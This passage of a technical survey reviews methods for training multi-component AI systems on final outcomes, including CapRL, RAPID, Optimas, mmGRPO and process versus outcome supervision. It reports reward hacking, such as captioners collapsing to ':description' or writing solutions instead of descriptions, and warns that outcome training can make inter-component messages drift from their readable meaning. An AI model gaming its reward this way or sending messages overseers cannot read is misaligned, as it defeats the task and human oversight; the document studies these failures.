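One possible explanation is the size of the action module. The module in *ScaleVLA* passes the backbone's features through four trainable layers of its own before generating any movements, and these layers may learn to extract details that a smaller module would need the backbone to supply. The simulated tasks may also be too easy to reveal much of the harm from freezing, since several systems scored above 98% on two of the four sets. Yu and colleagues did not train an unfrozen version of any backbone, so their results do not show whether coupling would have helped.

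### What the two sides agree on

Driess and colleagues got their worst results when they froze the backbone, and Hancock and colleagues got theirs when they insulated it without action tokens. In both cases the backbone had no training signal about movement. A large action module may be able to compensate, but for most systems it is safer to provide one, so a team without good action tokens should let the movement loss update the backbone.

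The disagreement concerns systems that already train on action tokens and vision-language data. Whether action errors should also retrain the vision-language model in these systems seems to depend on the order of training, how the action module was prepared, and the relative importance of completing the task, following instructions and avoiding collisions. A developer would have to train the system both ways and compare the results in closed-loop tests, because the open-loop errors in the driving experiment barely differed.

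## How can outcomes train parts that gradients cannot pass through?

A robot's action module and vision-language model exchange internal features, so developers can decide whether the action module's errors update the vision-language model. When components exchange text, call tools or run on another company's servers, there is usually no gradient to pass or block. Engineers can still run the whole system, score the result and use the score to change a component, as with the score-function estimator. This is difficult because every score requires at least one run, and each run may depend on several components.

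### Rewarding captions for correct answers

The simplest case is a captioner followed by a language model that answers questions from the captions. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write several captions for each image. A small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, then used each caption to answer multiple-choice questions about the image. The caption's reward was the share of questions answered correctly. The captioner never received the questions, so it could earn a high reward only by describing whatever someone might ask about.

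A larger vision-language model wrote the questions. Some could be answered by guessing, which would reward any caption, so the researchers kept only questions that a small vision-language model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. This left about 75,000 images. They also shuffled the answer options and sampled several answers for each caption, because language models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

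The training method was *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which compares outputs written for the same input. If caption $i$ has reward $R_i$, and the group of captions for that image has average reward $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$, the caption's training weight is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

Suppose four captions of one chart let the reader answer 25%, 50%, 50% and 75% of the questions. Their weights are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so training makes the last caption more probable and the first less probable. This is the score-function estimator with the group's average as its baseline, rescaled so that easy and hard images have similar influence.

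Xing and colleagues tested the captioner on eleven sets of questions, again with a text-only model answering from its captions. Average accuracy rose from 39.9% to 48.3%, the same as with captions from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model 24 times as large. Accuracy rose most on infographics, from 40.2% to 64.8%. It hardly changed on questions from mathematics competitions (22.6% to 23.4%).

Rewards from a model that judged the captions directly worked much worse. One judge, UnifiedReward, scored short captions higher, and the captioner wrote shorter and shorter captions until it produced only ":description". With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, the captioner learned to write long passages unrelated to the image. Average accuracy was 38.4% with the first judge and 42.5% with the second.

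The eleven tests closely resemble the reward, so some improvement on them is unsurprising. A second experiment is more independent of the reward. Xing and colleagues used the trained captioner to rewrite the captions in two existing datasets, then trained new vision-language models on either the old or the new captions of the same images. The new captions raised the models' average scores on twelve benchmarks from 56.7 to 58.7 with one dataset and from 57.1 to 59.9 with the other.

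*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026) later tested the published CapRL model on CaptionQA, which measures how much useful information captions preserve. The model scored 82.6, compared with 70.0 for the model it was trained from. But its captions were three times as long, and its score on CapArena, which compares captions by overall preference, fell from −34.0 to −50.6. When Ye and colleagues trained the same starting model to be accurate, complete and fluent as well, it improved less on CaptionQA (75.0) but scored much better on CapArena (−3.8).

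The reward also does not directly penalize an invented detail that none of the questions cover. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored CapRL's captions 63.8 for factual accuracy and Qwen3-VL-8B's 76.3. However, Qwen3-VL-8B is newer and larger than the model CapRL started from, so the reward may not explain the gap. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to video and reduces the reward for captions longer than 2,048 tokens. That limit prevents extreme padding, but it would not affect captions of the length Ye and colleagues measured.

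### Captions written for one question

A captioner that receives the question can leave out what the model reading its description does not need. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained such captioners in *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning*, using 38,870 questions about images, mostly in mathematics and science. They first called the method RACRO and later RAPID. For each question, the captioner wrote four descriptions, and a text-only reasoning model answered from each one. A description earned a reward of 1 if the resulting answer was correct.

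In the finished system, the reader receives a draft solution from the vision-language model as well as the description. Gou and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B answering alone | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-8B reading its description and draft solution | 47.5% |
| The same, after training the draft solutions on correct answers | 50.5% |
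| The same, after also training the descriptions on the reader's answers | 52.2% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving out the description | 53.2% |

The whole method raised accuracy by 11.2 points, but only 2.7 of those points came from rewarding descriptions based on the reader's answers. Passing the problem to a better reasoner helped twice as much. Gou and colleagues chose which stage of training to report by its accuracy on these same seven tests, so the absolute scores may be slightly too high. The comparison is still reasonably fair because they did this both with and without the description training.

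The penalty was necessary because the captioner began earning the reward more easily by solving the problem itself and writing the solution instead of a description. Gou and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward whenever the answer was correct but the output contained no description. With this penalty, more than 95% of outputs contained a description for the first 150 training steps, whereas the share fell rapidly without it. *Seeing with You* (2026) trains a describer and a solver together, each with its own reward, and also checks whether descriptions give away the answer.

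The choice of reader during training also affected accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter captioner reached a final accuracy of 51.9% when a weak reader supplied the rewards, 53.2% with a middling one and 51.3% with a strong one. Gou and colleagues suspect that the strong reader could succeed with short descriptions that missed details, while the weak one encouraged long descriptions containing attempted solutions. With a smaller captioner, the differences were under a point, so the ideal reader strength is uncertain.

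Showing the reader the draft solution during this training lowered accuracy to 49.5%, below the 50.5% the system achieved without training its descriptions. The reader could rely on the draft and ignore the descriptions, so the reward no longer depended much on the descriptions it was supposed to improve.

Gou and colleagues trained a captioner using rewards calculated only with R1-Distilled-7B, but it also worked with a range of other language models, and the benefit of training stayed the same or grew with stronger ones. This may be partly because the captions are in plain language, and a description that states the right facts is useful to most language models. Training the 7-billion-parameter captioner cost only about $146 in rented computing.

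### Learning a local reward from outcomes

In both of these systems, only one model stood between the trained component and the outcome. Systems with more components take more computation to test, and their components may need different kinds of changes. One might have trainable parameters, another only a prompt, and a third a single setting, such as the number of passages to retrieve. *Optimas*, by Wu and colleagues, handles all of these by learning a separate local reward for each component, which predicts how much the component's output will help the system.

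One of their systems answers questions that require facts from several documents. One component rewrites the question, a second extracts the important terms, a third retrieves passages, a fourth writes a hint and a fifth writes the answer. To train the rewriter's local reward, the program samples two rewrites of the same question. It then runs the later components several times on each rewrite and averages the scores of the final answers. If the first rewrite leads to an average of 0.8 and the second to 0.4, the program labels the first as preferred.

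The local reward $r_k(x_k,y_k)$ takes component $k$'s input $x_k$ and output $y_k$ and returns a number. Training gives the preferred output $y_k^+$ a higher number than the other output $y_k^-$ by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_k(x_k,y_k^+)-r_k(x_k,y_k^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

This loss is 0.69 when both outputs receive the same reward and 0.13 when the preferred output's reward is higher by 2. All the local rewards share one language model, Llama 3 8B, with a small separate output layer for each component.

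The goal is *local–global alignment*. Whenever the local reward ranks one output at least as high as another, the first should lead to an expected system score at least as high as the second:

$$r_k(x_k,y_k^+)\ge r_k(x_k,y_k^-)\ \Longrightarrow\ \mathbb{E}\big[R\mid y_k^+\big]\ge\mathbb{E}\big[R\mid y_k^-\big].$$

Here $R$ is the score of the final output, and the expectation averages over randomness in the later components. The condition concerns only how the local reward ranks outputs, so the reward does not have to predict the system's actual score.

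Once the program has these rewards, it picks a component at random and improves it without running the rest of the system on every attempt. If the component has trainable parameters, reinforcement learning adjusts them to raise the local reward. If it has only a prompt, the program compares a few candidate prompts and keeps the one with the highest average reward. For settings such as the choice of language model, the program tries several options and favours those with higher rewards.

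The program then runs the whole system on 20 validation examples and keeps the change only if the total score rises. An accepted change can make the old local rewards wrong. For example, if the answer writer has learned to use longer hints, the hint writer's reward should no longer favour short ones. So after each accepted change, the program collects a few new comparisons and continues training the rewards on these and some older ones.

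Wu and colleagues checked how often the local rewards ranked two outputs correctly. The rewards were right 78% of the time on average, with results ranging from 65% for a medical system to 91% for a programming system. GPT-4o, given 20 examples to learn from, was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Alignment is therefore only approximate, and the validation check has to catch many of the remaining mistakes. When the check uses 20 examples, it can miss some, because a single lucky answer changes the average by up to five points.

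A related method, *MASPO* (2026), improves the prompts of several cooperating agents without training a local reward. It scores each candidate prompt on how well the agent using it does its own job, how well the next agents do theirs, and how good the final output is. It also collects cases in which an agent meets its local goal but the system fails, which are examples of objective mismatch.

### Results on five systems

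The five systems each do a different task: recommending products to online shoppers, answering medical questions, searching a biomedical database, answering questions using several documents, and writing computer programs. Wu and colleagues compared Optimas with several other methods, including the prompt optimisers DSPy and TextGrad. REINFORCE trained the parameters of the recommendation system's models directly on the final score, and LLMSelector chose which language models the medical system used. All scores are out of 100.

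| System | Unoptimised | DSPy | Best competing method | Optimas | Runs used by Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 18.2 | 21.9 (REINFORCE) | 24.2 | 310 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 60.3 | 67.9 (LLMSelector) | 69.1 | 520 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 41.4 (DSPy) | 50.5 | 510 |
| Questions across documents | 33.8 | 44.9 | 44.9 (DSPy) | 50.5 | 2,020 |
| Programming | 36.7 | 33.8 | 35.7 (TextGrad) | 38.9 | 210 |

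Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems. DSPy greatly improved the system that answers questions across documents, but it made the recommendation and programming systems worse. The comparison probably understates what DSPy can do, because Wu and colleagues let it change only the prompt instructions and switched off its ability to add worked examples.

The published average gain over the best baseline is 11.92%, but the calculation does not use the highest competing score for two of the systems. The average gain is about 10.6% when measured against the highest other score in each row, including the unoptimised system's.

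Some of these gains come from very few examples. The recommendation test covers 99 shoppers, so Optimas got about three more right than the unoptimised system. The programming gain is one or two of 70 tasks. The improvements in biomedical search and in answering questions across documents are much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the local rewards. Optimas could adjust models, parameters and numerical settings that the prompt optimisers could not change. In the medical system, LLMSelector achieved most of the same gain just by choosing better language models, although it needed about 2,800 runs. The best evidence for the local rewards is a separate experiment in which Wu and colleagues trained one component with rewards of varying accuracy and found that more accurate rewards usually produced a better system.

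Optimas used 710 runs per system on average, compared with 790 for DSPy and 800 for TextGrad. For the recommendation system, the count consists of 120 runs to train the local rewards, 100 to update them and 93 to validate changes. The figure of 120 may be too low, because it covers two runs for each of 60 comparisons, but Wu and colleagues describe collecting 60 comparisons for each of three components. The total also leaves out about six hours of GPU time spent training two small models.

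### When no single change helps

Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their procedure settles on a *component-wise maximum*. Let $v$ be the list of all the components' settings and $l(v)$ the system's average score with those settings. At a component-wise maximum $v^*$,

$$l(v^*)\ \ge\ l(v_k,\,v^*_{-k})\quad\text{for every component }k\text{ and every setting }v_k,$$

where $v^*_{-k}$ means that all the other components keep their present settings. In words, changing any one component cannot raise the score. The proof assumes that the local rewards are perfectly aligned, that each step finds the component's best setting, and that this best setting is always unique. Even then, a change to two components at once might still help.

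Suppose one model, the describer, describes charts, and another, the reader, uses the descriptions to answer questions about the charts. The describer can write sentences (convention A) or tables (convention B), and the reader's prompt can tell it to expect either one. The system succeeds with the following probabilities.

| | Reader expects sentences (A) | Reader expects tables (B) |
|---|---|---|
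| Describer writes sentences (A) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Describer writes tables (B) | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If both components start with sentences, the system succeeds 60% of the time. Switching only the describer to tables lowers success to 20%, and so does switching only the reader. The program would reject each of these changes and stop at 60%, even though switching both components together would raise success to 90%.

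Better local rewards would not solve this problem. While the reader expects sentences, a sentence leads to a better outcome than a table, so a perfectly aligned reward for the describer would favour sentences. More data would only confirm this. The alignment condition compares one component's outputs given the other components' current behaviour, but the value of convention B depends on changing that behaviour too.

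Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the best overall settings, a limitation it shares with most ways of optimising complicated systems. Engineers can reduce the risk of missing better settings by starting from several different configurations or by testing changes to two components together. Testing pairs quickly increases the number of tests. With five components and three alternatives for each, there are 15 single changes to test but 90 changes to pairs. Engineers can sensibly begin with pairs that share an interface, where a convention is most likely to matter.

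### One reward for every component

Another approach is to train all the components at once and give each the system's final score. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) does this with mmGRPO, a version of GRPO. A language model program is ordinary code that calls a language model several times with different prompts, often with tools in between.

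For each input, mmGRPO runs the program 12 times and scores the final outputs. It then groups matching calls across the runs, such as every run's second search query, and gives each call the score of its run. Within each group, training makes calls from successful runs more probable and calls from failed runs less probable. As with repeated document searches, a useless query gets credit if a later one makes up for it. mmGRPO relies on these errors in credit averaging out over many runs, whereas Optimas holds the earlier outputs fixed and compares two alternatives for a single component.

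Unlike in ordinary GRPO, the calls in a group may also have different prompts. By the second query, each run may have retrieved different passages, so a query can score above average just because the first search went well.

Ziems and colleagues compared mmGRPO with MIPROv2, a DSPy method that improves prompts and can add worked examples, on two programs with several components. The first program removes private details from a request, sends it to a more capable outside model and writes a reply from the result. Its score combines the quality of the reply with how much private information leaked. The second searches Wikipedia four times for evidence about a claim, and its score is the share of the necessary passages it finds.

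| Training | Private requests, Llama 3.1-8B | Private requests, Qwen3-8B | Evidence search, Llama 3.1-8B | Evidence search, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 78.3 | 59.5 | 60.6 |
| MIPROv2 | 83.9 | 78.1 | 63.4 | 69.3 |
| mmGRPO | 83.9 | 83.3 | 60.2 | 71.0 |
| MIPROv2, then mmGRPO | 86.5 | 81.1 | 68.3 | 71.5 |

Neither MIPROv2 nor mmGRPO was consistently better, and using both gave the best result in three of the four columns. MIPROv2 used much less compute, taking 1.4 hours on one GPU on average, while mmGRPO took 18.7 hours on two. The scores are averages of three runs, and those for private requests with MIPROv2 varied by about five points, so the small differences there mean little.

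Individual searches suggest what the program learned from the shared reward. To check a claim about two actors in a web series, the untrained program searched with a complete question and found none of the three passages it needed. After training with mmGRPO, it searched with a string of names and keywords, which suited the search tool better, and found all three. Nobody had labelled keyword searches as better, so the program must have learned this from the final score. However, Ziems and colleagues chose such examples by hand, and the examples do not show how much of the average gain came from better queries.

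In one later experiment, Qwen3-8B's evidence-search score rose from 71.0 to 75.3 when the researchers grouped whole runs instead of individual calls. They also changed the loss and tuned the group and batch sizes, so the different grouping may not have caused the increase.

*Dr. MAS* (2026) found that the group of scores used for comparison affects how reliably training works. It trains teams of language-model agents on a shared reward, but compares each agent's scores with that agent's own average and standard deviation instead of the whole team's. Suppose a team succeeds 60% of the time, but calls its checking agent only on hard problems, where the team succeeds 30% of the time. Measured against the team's average, the checker's typical work looks poor. As with any baseline, using the checker's own average instead changes only how noisy the gradient is. The mean squared training weight,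 before rescaling, falls from 0.30 to 0.21.

In the *Dr. MAS* tests, using the team's figures made training unstable and slow, while using each agent's own figures gave the steadiest training and the best final result. When all the agents shared one model, *Dr. MAS* beat an earlier method, Stronger-MAS, by 2.5 to 4.8 points on three sets of mathematics problems. When each agent had its own model, it beat Stronger-MAS on two of the three. Using each agent's own figures is close to what mmGRPO already does by grouping calls of the same kind. Nobody appears to have compared either method with Optimas on the same systems.

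Separate averages reduce noise, but they do not identify which component deserved the reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that one shared-reward method does not directly address free-riding, in which an agent gets credit for the others' work. The same problem can arise inside a single model. In *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026), Cho, Park and Park trained a vision encoder on whether the model read the image correctly instead of on the model's final answer, and average accuracy rose from 35.2% to 37.2%.

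Updating every component at once does not necessarily avoid the chart system's trap either. Suppose the reader expects tables with probability $q$. The describer succeeds with probability $0.9q+0.2(1-q)$ if it writes a table and $0.2q+0.6(1-q)$ if it writes sentences, so tables are better only if $q$ is above about 0.36. Likewise, the reader should expect tables only if the describer writes them with a probability above the same threshold. If the describer starts by writing tables 30% of the time and the reader expects them equally often, the shared reward pushes both towards sentences, and the system's success rate moves towards 0.6. If both start at 50%, they move towards tables and a success rate of 0.9.

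The starting point can therefore decide the outcome, even when every component trains on the right objective. Prompt optimisation could help by moving both components to a better convention before training begins. That may be one reason why MIPROv2 followed by mmGRPO worked well, though Ziems and colleagues offer the more general explanation that better prompts produce more successful runs to learn from.

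## When is the final outcome too weak a signal to learn from?

A system that almost never succeeds gets nearly the same score whatever its components do, so the score gives little guidance on how to change them. This can happen even when the objective is exactly what the designer wants.

### Three pictures of a line

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) describes a simple task in which the final outcome is too weak a signal to learn from. Each picture contains one straight line, which slopes up (+1) or down (−1). The system receives $k$ pictures and has to give the product of their signs, so the answer for up, down and down is +1. One network gives each picture a score, and another turns the $k$ scores into an answer.

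In end-to-end training, the only loss was on the final answer. In what the researchers call decomposition, they also gave the first network the correct sign of each picture and trained on both losses. With the signs, the system learned the task within 2,500 steps for every $k$ they tried. Without them, it learned the task for one or two pictures but made no progress in 20,000 steps with three or more.

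A small calculation suggests why. Suppose that early in training the first network gets a sign right 55% of the time. Let $a$ be its chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong, here 0.1. If its errors on different pictures are independent and the second network multiplies the signs perfectly, the same difference for the final answer is $a^k$. As the first network improves, this rises at the rate

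$$\frac{d}{da}\,a^k=k\,a^{k-1},$$

which is 1 for one picture, 0.2 for two, 0.03 for three and 0.004 for four. Getting one picture right helps only if the network is also right about the others, and a network that is nearly guessing is wrong about them almost half the time. If the noise in each example stays about the same, training on three pictures needs roughly 1,100 times as many examples as training on one to show the direction of improvement equally clearly. With a label for every picture, the rate is 1 however many pictures there are.

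Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a related result for an idealised version of the task. They asked how much the gradient would change if the signs followed a different rule, since a gradient that is the same under every rule cannot teach the network which rule is correct. They showed that the variance of the gradient across rules is at most proportional, apart from constants, to

$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{d}}\right)^{k},$$

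where $d$ is the number of values in each input. For pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, this expression falls from 0.09 for one picture to 0.004 for three. They also measured the gradients in the real experiment at the start of training. With three or more pictures, the informative part was so small that random variation and the computer's own rounding errors could hide it. Gülçehre and Bengio had earlier seen a similar failure and blamed local minima, settings from which every small change makes the loss worse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue instead that the gradient contained too little information.

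Their other experiment isolates the effect of noise. A network reads a news item and divides money among $k$ stocks. Each item is about one stock, which always rises, while the rest rise or fall at random. Training on the profit gives the same average gradient as training on a local label, the name of the right stock. But the profit includes the random movements of the other stocks, so at the start of training its gradient has about $k$ times the variance, or 500 times for an index of 500 stocks. In this case, the local label removes noise without introducing objective mismatch.

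Multiplying signs is close to the worst case for end-to-end training, because a system that gets two of three signs right still gives the wrong answer. In most real tasks, partial improvement makes the outcome at least a little better. The networks were also small and started from random parameters, and engineers no longer build most systems that way.

### When success is rare

The same problem arises when components exchange text and engineers train them on sampled scores with the score-function estimator. Suppose a task has ten steps, the system gets each one right with probability 0.5, and only complete success earns a reward. Then only about one attempt in 1,000 (one in $2^{10}$) earns a reward. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, every training weight is zero. The table shows how often a group of 12 attempts, the number Ziems and colleagues used, would contain both successes and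 failures.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Groups of 12 that can teach something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 70% |

Pretraining can move a system from the top of this table towards the bottom. A language model that already gets most steps right succeeds often enough for the outcome to be informative. This helps explain why outcome rewards worked for the captioners and search programs that started from capable models. The last row has the opposite problem, because 30% of its groups contain only successes.

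In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic problems. They sampled 96 solutions to each problem, kept those with the right final answer, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the process. The share of wrong answers fell from 41.5% to 23.5%, although the researchers gave the model only five worked solutions, all in its prompt. An earlier team had used the same kind of training on a 6-billion-parameter model, which still got 89.3% of its answers wrong. The two tests were not identical, but the large difference fits the idea that a model must succeed fairly often before it can learn from its successes.

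Theoretical results that seem to conflict can be reconciled in the same way. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the extra data needed to learn from total scores, rather than from a separate reward for each step, grows only polynomially with the number of steps, as long as the training data cover good behaviour well. They measure coverage by the ratio of how often a good system would take a given action in a given situation to how often the data contain it. In the ten-step task, the largest such ratio is 1,024 if the system that produced the data gets each step right half the time, and only 2.9 if it does so 90% of the time.

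Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies processes in which this ratio grows exponentially with length. Each later step blurs the difference that an earlier one made, so the number of runs needed to judge an early step from the outcome also grows exponentially. More attempts from the same starting point add limited information because their results are correlated. If the correlation is 0.2, for example, no number of attempts gives more information than five independent ones.

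### Marking the steps

The usual answer to a weak outcome signal is *process supervision*, which gives feedback on each intermediate step, whereas *outcome supervision* uses only the final result. Action tokens similarly give a robot's vision-language model its own training signal about movement. Researchers have mostly compared process and outcome supervision on mathematics problems, where a single model writes every step.

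In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on final answers got 23.5% of answers wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained on human-written solutions. Their reasoning differed more, with a wrong step in 19.8% of the first model's correctly answered solutions and 11.4% of the second's. These last two figures are rough because annotators often disagreed about which steps were wrong.

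Uesato and colleagues also found that step labels are not always necessary. They trained a reward model to score partial solutions by predicting whether the final answer would be correct. Its predictions agreed better with people's judgements of the steps than with the final results it had trained on. When they used the reward model's scores to train the solution-writing model and choose among its attempts, only 5.5% of solutions with correct final answers contained a wrong step.

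On harder problems, step labels made a clearer difference. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition problems. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The step-trained model's choices were right 72.9% of the time and the outcome-trained model's 63.8%. The two models were trained on different solutions, but a smaller experiment with identical solutions also favoured step labels. They did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so these results don't show whether step labels would also make that model better at solving problems.

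The advantage of judges trained on individual steps may not extend far beyond mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared them with judges trained on final outcomes, using questions from 14 fields. The step-trained judges did better in a separate mathematics test, but across the 14 fields the outcome-trained judges did as well or better. A language model had labelled the steps in those fields, which introduced errors. A judge that looks for the first mistake also tends to reject a long solution that later corrects itself.

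Recent experiments have also used step rewards for training. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a half-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic. It answered 53.8% of the test questions correctly after training on final answers and 63.7% after training on the share of its steps that matched a reference solution. This would be expected if a weak model succeeds too rarely to learn much from outcomes. But in a check of 45 questions, only 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% of the outcome-trained model's. The step-trained model wrote longer solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves, even though the reward included a penalty for length. A model trained on a mixed reward, with 90% of the weight on steps and 10% on the answer, scored 61.1% and gave sound solutions 60% of the time.

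Other researchers report that training on outcome rewards can stall or even make a model worse. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data analysis agent trained on outcome rewards alone stopped improving after 200 training steps, as its outputs became less varied. With step rewards, it kept improving. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), outcome rewards made a model worse than before training at abductive reasoning, which works back from an observation to an explanation. Giving step rewards 20% of the weight reversed the decline.

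### Step rewards in a search system

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) make the comparison closest to a multi-component system in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*. Their language model writes search queries, picks out evidence from the documents a retriever returns, and answers the question. They trained it in several ways and measured exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer, averaged over five question sets.

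| Training | Questions used | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.0 |
| Imitating good steps | 5,000 | 23.9 |
| Outcome reward | 5,000 | 21.3 |
| Outcome reward | 10,000 | 32.0 |
| Step rewards | 5,000 | 34.5 |

Training on the outcome reward produced no useful improvement with 5,000 questions, but with 10,000 it raised the system's score by ten points. The objective was the same both times, so a weak signal explains the failure with less data better than a wrong one does.

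To calculate the step rewards, Zhang and colleagues let the system finish from each partial run several times, averaged the scores of the final answers, and subtracted a little for each extra step. This is another way of dividing credit for the outcome, similar to how Optimas compares two outputs of one component. GPT-4o had also produced the example steps, so the smaller model was learning from a stronger one. That alone cannot explain the gain, because simply imitating the preferred steps raised exact match by only two points. The method requires restarting the system from the middle of a run, which *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes is impractical for a robot that cannot be reset at will.

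With enough data, training only on the outcome reward works nearly as well. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) tested the published version of Zhang and colleagues' system against Search-R1, which was trained only on outcomes but with at least 18 times as many questions. Zhang and colleagues' system scored 32.6 and Search-R1 scored 32.0.

### A lower loss and worse answers

Kim and colleagues objected that step rewards calculated from final answers still give credit to a bad search that happens to lead to a good answer. They therefore trained a judge to mark each step as good or bad, depending on whether it was logical and whether the retrieved documents supported it. The value of a step was the average score of the answers it led to, plus 0.3 if the judge marked it good. They used pairs of alternative steps with different values as training data.

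Adding the judge raised exact match from 32.7 to 34.5. It also reduced the share of correct answers reached through at least one flawed step from 40.3% to 26.8%. But the model that identified the flawed steps had also labelled the judge's training data, so the system may partly have learned that model's preferences. Some of the 1.8-point gain in exact match may also be luck, because the weight of 0.3 was the best of those tried on the same five test sets. A weight of 0.5 gave 31.4, which is worse than having no judge.

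Another variant shows how badly a local signal can mislead. The system had failed completely on 1,456 training questions. For each failed run, Kim and colleagues added the judge's written criticism to the prompt and had the original model try again from the last good step. They kept new pairs only if the preferred step led to a clearly better final answer. This added about 4,700 pairs to the original 15,877.

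The training loss had the same form as the one for Optimas's local rewards, but in place of a learned reward it used

$$u(y)=0.1\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives step $y$ and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability the original model gave it. The loss is low when training has made the preferred step more probable relative to the rejected one. Training accuracy is the share of pairs in which $u$ is higher for the preferred step.

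| Training data | Loss | Training accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 0.42 | 81% | 34.5 |
| With the new pairs | 0.22 | 91% | 23.8 |

The training metric was much better with the new pairs, but exact match fell by 6 to 13 points on all five question sets.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to a difference between training and use. The new steps were full of comments on the criticism, such as explanations of why the previous attempt had been wrong, and the model chose its next action to suit that criticism. It had therefore learned to respond to criticism that it never receives in normal use. Wu and colleagues would call this a distribution mismatch. The filter could not catch the mismatch because it checked only the final answers, which were good when the criticism was in the prompt.

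This diagnosis is plausible, but Kim and colleagues did not test it, for example by removing the comments and retraining. It would also explain the low loss, because if the preferred steps have a recognisable style, a model can tell them from the rejected ones without learning anything about searching. But the two losses come from different sets of pairs, and the second set may have been easier.

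### Adding and multiplying

Step rewards can mislead even when every label is correct. Suppose one system always makes one mistake in a 100-step task, and another completes the task perfectly 90% of the time but gets only half the steps right in the remaining runs. If engineers score each run by its number of correct steps, the first system averages 99 and the second 95, although the first never completes the task correctly. Emadi calls this an objective mismatch, because summing the step rewards favors a system that is mostly right when the task requires every step to be right.

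Multiplying the steps' scores, as Lightman and colleagues did to rank solutions, removes the mismatch but brings back the weak signal, because improving one step hardly changes the product when most of the others are likely to fail. Emadi therefore suggests starting with the sum of the scores and moving gradually to the product as the system improves.

Most training methods for multi-component systems involve the same trade-off. Local signals are strong but may reward the wrong behavior, while the final outcome measures what matters but may be too weak a signal to learn from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes step rewards as denser but easier to exploit when engineers specify them badly. A team can get some idea of which problem is greater by running its system a few dozen times before training. If a fair share of the runs succeed, the outcome may be enough. If almost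 none do, the team will probably need step rewards, and should keep checking the final answers under real conditions of use.

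## Do parts trained on the outcome still do the job they are named for?

Training on the final outcome can make a system better at its task while its components stop doing what their names suggest. Gou and colleagues saw a mild case in which the answers were correct but their captioner had begun to write solutions instead of descriptions.

This matters for oversight because people usually inspect a system at its interfaces, by reading the transcript, the retrieved passages or the messages between agents. Finding a faulty step in a log and repairing a component's output by hand both depend on this text meaning what it appears to mean.

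### Why the outcome leaves the meaning open

Suppose a captioner and a language model train together on the final answer. If the captioner swapped the words "red" and "green" and the language model learned to swap them back, every answer would stay the same. The same is true of any one-to-one relabelling $\sigma$ of the messages. If the upstream component applies $\sigma$ to its output and the downstream component reverses it, the system computes

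$$f_2\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(f_1(x)))\big)=f_2\big(f_1(x)\big).$$

An outcome loss depends only on the final output, so it is equal for all codes that lead to the same output. Just ten words can be matched to ten meanings in 3,628,800 ways, and only one of these codes is ordinary English. A local loss on human captions would strongly favour that one.

Components that have already learned English start out using words with their ordinary meanings, but the outcome loss does nothing to preserve those meanings. If a noisy update slightly changes how one component uses a word, the downstream component can adapt, and the new use may persist.

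A fixed downstream component limits this drift because it cannot learn a new code. The model that answered from the captions in *CapRL* did not change during training, which may be one reason the captions remained readable. But a fixed component can still work better with odd messages, as the translation component did when it received "want to" instead of what the lecturer had said.

### Two translators and their English

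*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) joined two small translation models, one from French to English and the other from English to German. Both had first learned to translate using transcripts of talks. They were then trained together on image captions in French and German, without the English versions.

The second translator learned from an ordinary gradient to raise the probability of the correct German. The first received the logarithm of that probability as its reward and learned through the score-function estimator. The researchers scored both the intermediate English and the final German with BLEU.

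| Training on captions | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second translator only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both translators | 12.38 | 24.51 |

Training both translators raised the German score by eight points and cut the English score by more than half. Training the second translator alone raised the German score by six points, so most of the gain did not require changing the English.

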